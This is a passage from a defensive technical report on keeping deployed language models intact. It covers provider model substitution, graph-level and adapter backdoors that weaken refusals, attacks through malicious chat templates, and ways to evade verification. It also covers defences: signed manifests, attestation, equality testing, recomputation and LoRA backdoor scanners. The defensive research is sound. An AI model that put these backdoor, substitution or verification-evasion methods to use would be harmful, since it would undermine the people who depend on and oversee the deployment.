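Suppose the company rents a large model instead of running its own, and the provider quietly sends some requests to a smaller one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of replacing Llama 3.1 405B with the 70-billion-parameter version to save memory and computing costs, and describes such substitution as "potentially benign in intent". Mechanically, this is full-model replacement for the affected requests, but the person who made the change had permission to operate the server.

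When a provider substitutes a cheaper model for the one a customer approved and paid for, whether the change violates integrity depends on whose authorisation counts. The provider authorised it, but the customer did not, whatever the provider's motive. Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it advance the attacker's interests. A cheaper model can have the same effect as mild sabotage, but it has no hidden trigger and does not target a particular victim.

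Papers disagree even about whether lower precision makes a model different or is an ordinary setting. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* counts undisclosed 8-bit compression as substitution, while *API-TAIL* treats a service as honest if it advertises 8-bit weights or doesn't state a precision. The disagreement matters to the company because, as the quantization attacks showed, changing a model's precision can also change its behaviour.

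Other changes are easier to tell apart from substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested an audit that estimates what share of answers comes from a different model. The estimate was 53 per cent when every answer came from a different model, and 4 per cent when the provider had only slightly changed the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. *API-TAIL* mixed its own test answers rather than catching a real provider. The results also don't show motive, so a customer who detects a substitution still has to find out whether it was done to save money, by mistake or as an attack.

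Customers who use their own adapters may have some accidental protection if a provider swaps in a smaller model. An adapter trained for the 405-billion-parameter Llama has the wrong dimensions for the smaller version, so the provider would have to drop or retrain it. The adapter would still fit a compressed copy of the original model, which has the same dimensions.

### Identical weights in a changed program

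An attacker can also change the behaviour of a deployed model without altering any of its original weights. Some file formats, such as the widely used ONNX, store a computation graph, which lists the operations the software performs on the weights and the user's input. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added a backdoor to the graphs of two small models. Their attacker can modify the exported model file but doesn't retrain the model.

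The added operations check for a trigger phrase and, when it appears, shift the model's activations in a direction that makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Otherwise the original computation runs unchanged. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 62 per cent for Phi-3 mini and from 0 to 70 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. The modified models took about 1.2 per cent longer to answer, or about 5 milliseconds on a 400-millisecond request. The researchers found that ordinary answers looked the same as before.

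*ShadowLogic* behaves much like a backdoored adapter. Bozoukov and colleagues found that one fixed vector could replace their minimal adapters with little loss, and *ShadowLogic* also applies a vector, but only when a condition is met. That condition is an explicit instruction rather than something the model learned, so the attacker decides exactly what counts as a match, and a tester is less likely to set it off with a similar phrase. But someone who compares the graph with a trusted version can see the extra operations, whereas a learned trigger is hidden among ordinary weights.

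Schulz and colleagues write that traditional model checksums don't detect the attack, which is true of checksums that cover only the weights. A hash of the complete model file, including the graph, would change, so they recommend hashing or signing the graph. They also note that ONNX has no built-in check.

A chat template can do similar damage with even less effort, as the malicious templates found on Hugging Face showed. Under this report's definitions, neither attack substitutes an adapter, a base or a full model, but both violate the deployment's integrity. An approved manifest therefore has to cover the graph, the template and the inference code as well as the weights.

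### Behaviour, storage and access

Suppose an engineer merges the malicious finance adapter into the base at high enough precision that rounding doesn't matter. The assistant gives the same answers as before, so the only differences are in storage and access. The attacker must now replace a 16 GB file instead of an 84 MB one and may have to wait for a restart, and the company can no longer unload the adapter. The replacement also changes a different file's hash, and a different group of employees may have permission to write that file.

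The merged model still inherits most of the approved model's abilities and style, and its trigger still works on the same invoices. These properties depend on how much the attacker changed the original model, not on which file holds the change. The extent of the change also largely determines the cost of training and how much the attacker needs to know. The number of people affected depends instead on which requests the server sends through the altered part.

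The company can use the differences in how components are stored to decide which files to protect and who may replace them. These differences are much less useful for designing behavioural tests, because a tester who sees only the model's answers usually can't tell whether a backdoor is in an adapter, a merged matrix or the computation graph.

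## Checking which weights are running

The company with four assistants can check for a substitution by comparing the files on its server with the ones it approved. It doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger to do this. Customers of a hosted service usually have to infer a substitution from the model's answers.

### One adapter from training to serving

Suppose a training job produces version 7 of the finance adapter, an 84 MB weight file with a small configuration file. The training system immediately computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short value that depends on every bit of the file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one bit of one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A processor that hashes 1 GB per second takes less than a tenth of a second for the adapter and 16 seconds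 for a 16 GB base model.

The training system also writes a provenance record, which lists the machine that ran the job, the time, and the hashes of the base weights, training data and code used to make the adapter. Testers then try the adapter with the base weights and settings that the company will use in deployment. They record the results under the adapter's hash rather than its name, because any file can be named "finance-assistant".

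If the adapter passes, the release system adds it to the deployment's manifest. The manifest lists the base weights, tokenizer, chat template, configuration files, inference code and all four adapters, with a hash of each. It should also tie each hash to a name. Otherwise, the server would accept the company's legal adapter stored under the finance adapter's name. A version number lets the server refuse an old manifest that includes an adapter the company has since withdrawn.

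An attacker who could edit both the adapter and the manifest could replace the adapter and change the manifest to match, so the release system signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. When the server starts, it checks the signature and hashes every file. It stops if a hash differs from the manifest, a file is missing or an extra file is present.

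| Record | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | A file is identical to one that somebody hashed earlier | Who made the file, and whether the recorded hash is genuine |
| Manifest | The deployment contains the listed files and no others | Who wrote the list |
| Signature | Someone with the private key signed this exact list | Whether that person was honest and careful |
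| Provenance record | The base, data and code that the training system recorded | Whether the data was poisoned or the training system compromised |

Companies can use existing software for part of this. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in 2025. The software hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. It can sign with an ordinary key pair or with Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a person's or program's account and records it in a public log. A base model's developer can sign the base this way, but the company still needs its own manifest for the combination of base, adapters and settings it serves.

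### Whether file hashes are useless against adapters

A company can detect more kinds of change by hashing more files. Trend Micro's claim that file-hash checks are useless against malicious adapters is true only if the company hashes only the base weights.

| What the attacker does | Hashes of the base only | Hashes of the base and approved adapters | Signed manifest of every component |
|---|---|---|---|
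| Alters the base weights | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Replaces an approved adapter | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Attaches an extra adapter | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Changes an adapter's scale in its configuration | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Edits the chat template | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Gets a malicious adapter approved and signed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Trend Micro recommends scanning for "unexpected adapters", and the simplest way to find one is to compare the files with a manifest. If somebody downloads a malicious adapter from a public hub, a hash can confirm that the download matches what the publisher uploaded, but it won't reveal that the upload was malicious.

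The bottom row shows the main weakness of file checks. Poisoned training data, a dishonest engineer or a compromised training system can all produce a malicious adapter before the company computes the first hash. Once the company signs it, every server will accept it. Finding such an adapter requires scanning or testing its contents.

### Approval by several people

If the company requires two people to approve each release, the release system should hold the private key itself and use it only after both have approved the same hash. Alternatively, each server could accept only releases with valid signatures from any two of three authorised people. An attacker would then have to steal two keys, and the company could still release an update if one person lost theirs.

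If the tests didn't set off an adapter's trigger, both reviewers will probably approve it. The second reviewer is more useful for checking the provenance record. An adapter that an engineer trained at home, or one whose training data has an unfamiliar hash, should not pass.

The company also needs to protect the records. Banerjee and Aarne include access controls and tamper-proof logging among the basic measures for infrastructure security. If a thief uses a stolen signing key, a log that nobody can edit will show the unexpected signature, though it won't stop the thief from signing.

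RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends restricting access to weights, encrypting them and keeping them on secure servers. It lists model theft as a threat for all six of its controls but doesn't list substitution for any of them, though its explanations mention tampering. That fits Banerjee and Aarne's complaint that integrity gets less attention than confidentiality. The same controls can also give some protection against substitution, since an attacker who can't write to the store can't replace anything in it. Encryption helps with integrity only if the method also detects changes and the attacker lacks the key.

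### Weights that are still in training

Hash checks need a finished file. Every training step changes the weights, so no approved hash exists for the next version. The company can still hash each snapshot when the training system saves it and check that hash before training resumes, which would reveal a change to the stored snapshot.

Hashing saved snapshots wouldn't reveal a change made in memory during training. Suppose the system saves a snapshot every 100 steps and an attacker alters the weights at step 150. The snapshot at step 200 contains the alteration, and its hash matches because it was computed from the altered file. The company could repeat steps 100 to 200 on another machine, but the two results would probably differ even without an attack. Graphics cards may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change how the sums are rounded. The company would have to decide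 how large a difference to tolerate, and a small malicious change might fall within that limit.

Servers used for reinforcement learning have the same problem, because their weights keep changing. A practical solution is to keep these servers separate from the ones employees use, then test and hash the finished weights before deploying them.

### The gap between checking a file and loading it

If a server hashes an adapter file to check it and later reopens the same path to load it, an attacker may replace the file in between, causing the server to load weights it never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

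Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image and video models, had such a flaw until 2026. Some models come with their own code, which the library is supposed to run only with the user's permission. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traced the flaw to a download split into two requests. The library fetched a configuration file, checked whether the model needed custom code, and then fetched the rest of the model without requiring the same version. If someone changed the repository between the requests, the library could run code it had not checked. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), a public record of the flaw, gives it a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and notes that a working demonstration exists.

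Zaban and Shani reported the flaw on 19 March, and Hugging Face fixed it in version 0.38.0 on 30 April. (Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates the release to 1 May.) The new version performs the check at the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani also suggest requesting one exact version of a repository, known as pinning a revision, so that both requests return files from the same version.

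Pinning would not have protected against a related flaw, in which the library skipped the check for models in a local folder. A company's private copy of a model is therefore safe to load only if somebody has reviewed its code and recorded its hashes. Zaban and Shani found a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. After a user had given permission, transformers could run a newer version of a model's code than the one the user had reviewed, although it printed a warning.

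These flaws concerned program code, but the same gap exists for weights. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, replaced a file of base weights after their server had checked its hash. When the server read the file again to load the weights, all 180 of its answers changed. When it instead built the model from the checked bytes it had kept in memory, none changed. They also replaced the file before the check in 24 runs, and the server rejected it every time.

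A read-only disk also closes the gap. In another test, the server's user account tried 24 times to write to the protected files and failed each time. The model gave identical answers whether the server loaded it from the checked bytes or went back to the file path. The median load time was 6.2 seconds from the checked bytes and 5.6 seconds from the path, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Weights in memory

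The weights can still change after the server has loaded them, through a runtime loading interface, an intruder on the host or a memory fault. The server can hash the weights in memory, but the result often won't match the file's hash, because serving software may rearrange the weights, split them across several graphics cards or quantize them while loading them. The company therefore needs a second set of reference hashes, which it can make by loading the approved files on a trusted machine with the same software and settings.

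Even these references may not work on a server that merges and unmerges adapters while it runs, because adding an adapter's contribution to the base and subtracting it again can leave small rounding differences that change the hash. The company could keep the adapters separate or periodically reload the base from a checked file.

Periodic checks can also miss a brief substitution. If the server hashes its memory once an hour and an attacker loads a malicious adapter for ten minutes at a random time, the check has a one-in-six chance of finding it. More frequent checks would help only against an attacker who can't interfere with them. Someone who controls the host can alter the checking program to always report the expected hash.

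### Hardware attestation

Attestation addresses this with hardware that the host's administrator doesn't control. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a machine whose memory the processor protects from everything else running there. When the environment starts, the machine hashes the software it loads, and the processor signs the hashes with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. A remote verifier can check the signature and compare the hashes with approved values. In Intel's version, TDX, the isolated area is a whole virtual machine called a trust domain.

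A record of which software started doesn't by itself identify the weights it loaded later. Li, Ma and Yan built a system to connect the two for a private adapter. A cloud operator supplies the machine, an owner supplies the adapter and a client sends requests. The adapter stays encrypted until the owner has verified the trust domain and released the key. The client also verifies the trust domain itself before sending a question.

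The system ties several things together:

- The hardware signs a value computed from a fresh random number and the encryption key of the current connection, so an attacker can't reuse an old attestation or present it from another machine.
- The application is part of a fixed, read-only disk image. Its hash, and those of the operating system's core and the start-up settings, have to match values that both parties have approved.
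- The application checks the base weights, tokenizer and adapter against a manifest, then loads the same bytes that it checked.
- It checks the adapter's 392 matrices and its scale before using them, and users can't switch the adapter off.

The last check is whether the serving software applies the adapter, which hashes can't show. Sandha and colleagues found that the software can load the right adapter and silently fail to apply part of it. Li, Ma and Yan compared answers with the adapter on and off, and the answers differed in all 144 comparisons. They also started the system with a modified program that still reported its old name, and with altered start-up settings. In both cases the verifiers rejected the attestation, the owner did not release the key, and the client did not send its questions.

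### What attestation costs and leaves out

The whole service took 0.94 per cent longer per request than running the model directly, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.64 to 1.26 per cent. Both versions ran inside the trust domain, so this figure includes the time added by the connection and the surrounding service, but not any time TDX itself adds compared with an ordinary machine.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues (2025) did compare a protected server with an unprotected one. They used a different technology, running an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on an NVIDIA H100 graphics card with its own trusted execution environment.

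| Measurement | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

A busy service would lose little capacity at these rates, though its users would wait slightly longer for an answer to begin. The measurements come from one model on one card, so they are a rough guide to the overhead in a larger deployment.

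The TDX system is further from ordinary use. It ran Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, at 4 bits on a processor with no graphics card. It serves one fixed adapter and refuses to load another. The company could run a separate copy for each of its four assistants, but it would lose the savings from sharing a base. Li and colleagues leave switching and updating adapters to future work. On a server with many adapters, attestation would also have to show which adapter answered each request.

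The experiments used a rented cloud machine with an outdated security version. A strict policy rejected the machine, so the experiments continued under a policy that made an exception. A company would have to accept the same risk or find another provider. The system also relies on Intel's hardware being secure, and its threat model excludes side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from indirect signals such as timing.

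Any form of attestation can show that the approved adapter is running, but an approved adapter with a backdoor would pass every check in this system. Attestation therefore mainly protects the company against substitution by the people who run its machines, or by intruders who have taken over those machines.

### Testing a service through its answers

A customer without access to the files or to attestation can compare the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. The answers will differ even if the models are identical, because models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the customer has to judge whether the answers differ more than chance would explain.

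Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. They used these counts as a measure of similarity and calculated

distance = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Suppose two trusted answers to the same prompt agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two of the service's answers, but a trusted answer and a service answer agree at only 10. The distance between the two sets is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If the same model produced both sets, the distance should be close to zero. The customer can estimate how large a distance chance could produce by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the sets and recalculating the distance each time.

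With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for compressed and watermarked versions of a model. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) When the researchers swapped one model for another, the test always detected the change, except between Llama models, where it did so about three-quarters of the time. It also detected full fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time. This worked even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a change to a model's weights can be detectable on text unrelated to the task the change was meant for.

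Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Those services have probably changed since. A difference doesn't prove that anyone swapped the model, because undisclosed compression or faulty settings could also cause one. Together AI passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded it.

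The method worked less well when Cai and colleagues tried it on models compressed to 8 bits. For smaller models, it rarely detected the compression even when every answer came from the compressed version. For larger ones, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from that version. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* found a similar difference between model sizes when it analysed Gao's published answers with a different method. That method detected 8-bit compression almost perfectly in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 but did no better than chance on the eight-billion-parameter version.

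Other ways of examining the text also have problems. When Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, the answers usually gave the correct model family but not the size or precision, and an instruction from the operator could make a model give a false name. The researchers also compared the services' answers with those from a local copy, always taking the most probable token, which should remove the randomness. In 100 queries, the answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

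Log probabilities, the scores that a model gives to the tokens it considers, contain more information than the model's text output. A customer who has a trusted copy of the model to compare with can use them to detect compression and small version changes. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues listed didn't supply log probabilities. A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to customers works reliably against a determined provider.

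Newer tests need fewer or shorter answers but still need a reference for comparison. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) limits an audit to a few hundred output tokens and compares them with answers from a service the customer trusts. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds fingerprints for 16 models and estimates the share of requests a service has diverted. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Gao's test to three unofficial resellers and finds differences from the official models. It warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

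These tests could reveal a substituted adapter if it changed ordinary answers, as Red Hat's demonstration adapter did. The company would need prompts that use the finance adapter, and a trusted machine running the approved base model and adapter to produce answers for comparison. An adapter made more carefully, to leave ordinary answers unchanged, could well pass.

### Recomputing the answers

The company can check individual answers if it knows the seed, the starting value from which the server generates its random numbers. A second machine with the same weights, prompt and seed should pick the same token at each step, except occasionally when two tokens are almost tied and rounding decides between them.

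*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to detect weight theft. An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the model in its answers by choosing slightly unusual tokens. The verifier recomputes the answers on an isolated machine and measures how plausible each token is, given the seed. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of what was possible without the check. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

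The same check can detect a substituted base, adapter or full model if the verifier has the approved weights. Suppose the finance assistant should write "reject" for a given invoice and seed, but a malicious adapter makes it write "approve". The verifier would flag that word unless the two words had been almost tied. The rest of the answer might follow from "approve", so the evidence could be a single token. Rinberg and colleagues designed the method to catch theft, so this use of it is an inference from how it works.

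Their method can't detect that an approved model is itself malicious, because the verifier would reproduce the same bad answer. The researchers acknowledge this limit for a model whose intended behaviour includes revealing its own weights.

*DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a closely related method, recommends checking 5,000 to 10,000 tokens together. That works well for finding a wrong setting that affects every answer, but averaging over so many tokens could hide a single changed word, such as a false approval. A company worried about backdoors would also want an alarm for any single token that the approved model would almost certainly not have picked.

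Some methods check the model's internal activations instead of its random choices. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider supply compact hashes of the activations, which a verifier can compare with its own calculation. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could generate an answer in any way it liked, then run the finished text through the genuine model and submit the activations from that run. For example, the malicious adapter could write "approve", and the approved adapter could then produce matching activations.

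If a server supplied a mathematical proof that it did the right calculation, a checker would not need to repeat the calculation. Rinberg and colleagues report that generating such a proof for a model of Llama 2's size takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. At 100 seconds per token, the proof for a 200-token answer would take more than five hours.

All of these methods need cooperation from the provider or access to a trusted copy of the weights. The company with four assistants has both, because it runs the servers itself. Recomputation would be most useful for checking a server that the company suspects someone has taken over.

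### Rare triggers

Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in one ordinary query in a million. If each query has probability p of containing the trigger, the chance that at least one of n random queries contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.000001 and n = 10,000, this comes to 0.00995, so a tester who sends 10,000 random queries has about a 1 per cent chance of setting off the backdoor. A 95 per cent chance would take about three million queries. If the trigger is a meaningless string that never occurs in ordinary queries, no number of random queries will set it off.

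The number of different prompts matters more than the number of answers. Gao's test collects 250 answers from only 25 prompts, so its chance of including a trigger that appears in one in a million prompts is about 0.0025 per cent. Even if one of the 25 prompts contained the trigger, the test would average its strange answers with those from the other 24.

Testers are more likely to come across a trigger taken from everyday business. In the earlier example, the attacker's supplier sent one of about 4,000 invoices each month. A random sample of 10,000 invoices would include at least one from that supplier about 92 per cent of the time. The testers would still have to notice that the approval was wrong.

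If the company recomputes live requests, it doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the attacker, or a customer by accident, eventually supplies it. Recomputing 1 per cent of requests at random gives the company a 1 per cent chance of checking any given false approval, and about a 10 per cent chance of checking at least one out of ten. Checking every request would take less computing time than generating the answers again, because a model can process a finished text in one pass, which according to Rinberg and colleagues is typically three to ten times as fast as producing it token by token. The company would still discover the problem only after the backdoor had fired, unless it held back payments until the check was complete. Comparing the adapter's hash with the manifest could reveal the substitution before the first invoice arrived.

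## Finding and removing malicious behaviour in an adapter

File checks can't reveal a backdoor that somebody added to the finance adapter before the company approved it. To find one, the company has to look for suspicious patterns in the weights or run the adapter and watch what it does.

### How a weight scan works

A weight scan compares an adapter's weights with those of adapters known to be clean or malicious. It doesn't run the model, so nobody has to guess the trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a fairly simple scanner that works in four steps.

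First, it multiplies the two thin matrices B and A to get the update BA for each weight matrix. A and B aren't very informative separately, because doubling A and halving B changes both but leaves BA the same.

Second, it computes the update's singular values, which measure its strength along each of its main directions.

Third, it summarises each update with five statistics:

- the largest singular value
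- the overall size, or Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries
- the concentration, which is the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy, which is higher when the singular values are more even
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

Suppose one rank-4 update has singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another has 5, 1, 1 and 1. We can calculate the first four statistics directly from these values.

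| Statistic | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 4 | 5 |
| Overall size | 5.48 | 5.29 |
| Concentration | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Entropy | 1.28 | 1.07 |

The two updates are about the same size, but the second has most of its strength in one direction. The researchers expected backdoored adapters to look more like the second, because a rule that links one trigger to one response is simple and may dominate the update.

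Fourth, the scanner turns the statistics into a score. The researchers used the four attention matrices in one layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. They then used adapters they had trained themselves to fit a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight and combines them into a probability. The scanner flags any adapter that scores above a threshold.

They did this separately for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. For each model, they calibrated the scanner on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on another 50 of each. It made no errors on any of the three.

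These are very good results, but the tests were small. A scanner that wrongly flagged nearly 6 per cent of clean adapters would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none in a test of 50. The poisoned test adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration set, so the tests measured how well the scanner recognises familiar backdoors in new adapters. The researchers assumed the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector, and they describe protection against one who does as an open problem.

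The most useful statistic also varied by model. On average, concentration was best for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma, while overall size was only a little better than guessing for all three. Scanning adapters for a different base therefore requires a new set of labelled examples. At six minutes each, the time Red Hat's small adapter took, training 500 adapters would take 50 hours on one graphics card, and longer on a larger base.

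### Letting a classifier find the pattern

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) gives a neural network an adapter's whole weight update, rather than statistics chosen in advance. For Llama-2-7B, the input is 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or more than a billion numbers per adapter. The researchers built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, then trained the network on 80 per cent of them and tested it on the rest.

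On Llama-2-7B, PEFTGuard classified between 98.3 and 100 per cent of adapters correctly in each of 11 combinations of dataset and attack. Its accuracy was in the same range for one of the attacks on seven base models. An older detector that examines a model's internal representations scored 51 per cent on that attack.

Sun and colleagues report that PEFTGuard also recognised kinds of attack missing from its training set. They also report that it was highly robust to five ways of altering an adapter to fool it, one using random noise and four using calculated changes. There is therefore more evidence that PEFTGuard can cope with an attacker who adapts than there is for the simpler scanner. But these tests don't cover every way of adapting, and an unfamiliar attack can pass without any such changes, as Ding's pair of Llama adapters did.

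Both scanners read only attention matrices, but many developers now adapt the feed-forward matrices as well. To find the source of a backdoor in an adapter that modified all seven matrices in each layer, Lelle intervened on one type of matrix at a time and measured whether the trigger still worked. Intervening on the feed-forward down matrices in the middle and later layers cut the trigger's success rate from 73 to 3 per cent. Doing the same to the attention value matrices made no meaningful difference. Training may still have left traces of the backdoor in the attention matrices, but a scanner for current adapters should probably read every matrix the adapter modifies.

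### Behavioural tests and weight scans on new models

Lelle also built one detector of each type for adapters that screen messages for prompt injection. The behavioural detector reuses the test that puts various phrases in front of malicious messages, and calculates two statistics from the results. The average pass rate reveals backdoors that respond to many phrases. The second statistic shows whether any phrase stands out from the rest, which reveals narrower backdoors.

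The weight-based detector measures the size of the update to each matrix, adjusts for the matrix's dimensions, and calculates how much the adjusted sizes vary across the adapter. The variation increases if poisoning enlarges the updates to some matrices much more than others.

The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned adapter above a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

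| Base model and test phrases | Behavioural detector | Weight-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, some phrases similar to the trigger | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, no phrases similar to the trigger | About 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Worked at the original threshold | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Worked at the original threshold | 0.56 |

The first two rows come from the same 34 adapters. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the behavioural detector still caught 83 to 87 per cent of the poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. The weight-based detector caught all the remaining poisoned adapters.

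On the larger Qwen model, the weight-based detector did little better than chance because the random seed for each training run affected the weights more than the poisoning did. On Llama, it separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly after Lelle switched from measuring the variation in update sizes to measuring their average. With a threshold set for rank-16 adapters, the detector missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An adapter's configuration file lists its rank, so a scanner can use a separate threshold for each rank, but someone has to calibrate them all.

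The behavioural detector transferred better, but the evidence is limited. The Llama test used only four adapters, too few to measure how often the detector would flag clean ones. The detector's performance also depends on the phrases it uses. The statistic for finding a standout phrase failed completely with the trigger about an administrator's override.

Behavioural testing is also easier for a program with two possible answers, where one mistake is clearly dangerous, than for a general assistant. It therefore suits the finance assistant, which approves or rejects invoices. Listing every kind of bad answer the legal assistant might give would be much harder.

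Using both detectors makes sense for the company, which knows its base model and the rank of its adapters and can train clean adapters on its own data to calibrate a weight scan.

### Why most alerts could be false

Suppose a public hub scans a million adapters, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones.

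| | Malicious | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are correct, or about 1 in 100. The detector is rarely wrong about any given adapter, but there are so many clean adapters that the 1 per cent it wrongly flags far outnumber the malicious ones.

The scan is still useful because it narrows the search from a million adapters to about ten thousand, and an unflagged adapter has only about a one in a million chance of being malicious. But a hub that automatically removed every flagged adapter would remove about a hundred benign ones for each malicious one.

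Catching all 100 malicious adapters would hardly change the share of alerts that are correct, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent of clean adapters would leave about 100 false alarms and make half the alerts correct. However, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, testers would need to run the detector on about 30,000 clean adapters without a single false alarm. That is more than twice the number of adapters in PEFTGuard's collection.

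A second detector can also filter out false alerts. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would confirm about 98 of the 99 correct alerts and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Two detectors that examine the same weights may well have the same errors, so a weight scan followed by a behavioural test is probably better.

The company with four assistants may have a more specific reason for suspicion, such as a log entry showing that an unknown account wrote to the private store. Suppose its engineers therefore put the chance that the finance adapter is malicious at 1 in 100 before they scan it. An alert from the original detector would raise that chance to 1 in 2.

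### Whether some backdoors are impossible to detect

Even a perfectly calibrated detector may face a mathematical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. The researchers proved two results about whether the bank could discover this.

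| | Bank can only query the model | Bank can read the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of model that use random features |
| How the firm adds the backdoor | It adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature | It tampers only with the random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge the signatures | Certain problems, such as some involving lattices, are too hard for any efficient algorithm |
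| What the bank can't do | Find any input on which the clean and backdoored models differ | Tell a backdoored model from a clean one |

Neither result rules out weight scans of LoRA adapters. The first result applies only to detection by querying the model, whereas a scanner reads the weights. The first result also requires a model that can verify signatures, and its proof doesn't show how to fit signature verification into a small adapter.

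The second result holds even against someone who reads the weights, but only in models that pass their input through random functions or a single hidden layer of random weights. LoRA also starts with random numbers in A, but training then changes both A and B, and the adapter works inside a deep transformer, so the proof doesn't cover it. Some backdoored adapters may still be undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their method extends to other popular training algorithms.

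Their results are also compatible with PEFTGuard's high accuracy, because they show that undetectable backdoors can exist in certain models, while PEFTGuard's tests used backdoors made by ordinary methods.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that if an attacker teaches a model a trigger rule through poisoned training data, a defender with similar data could recover it. Suppose the model learns the rule from 50 labelled examples. A defender with 50 similar examples, correctly labelled as triggered or not, could run the same training process and recover the rule about as accurately. The attacker couldn't use this method to teach the model a rule that is too hard for any efficient process to learn.

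In Kaneko's tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was simple enough to learn, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The argument doesn't cover how the defender gets examples of the trigger. After an incident, the finance department might have some invoices that the assistant wrongly approved, but it probably won't have any when it first reviews the adapter. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from noticing that a backdoor exists. Noticing one sounds easier, but the proof doesn't address it.

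The proof covers the attack on the prompt-injection screener, in which the hidden rule enters through labelled examples. But someone who substitutes a finished adapter can also choose the random numbers or write the weights directly, and Kaneko notes that earlier cryptographic backdoors used those routes. So for LoRA adapters, nobody seems to have proved that undetectable backdoors are either possible or impossible.

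Goldwasser and colleagues suggest one remedy that doesn't depend on detection. The customer supplies the random numbers, and the firm proves that it ran the agreed training algorithm with them. Producing the proof takes much more work than the training. The method is also less useful if the customer is paying for the firm's expertise and can't specify the algorithm in advance.

### Steering the model as it runs

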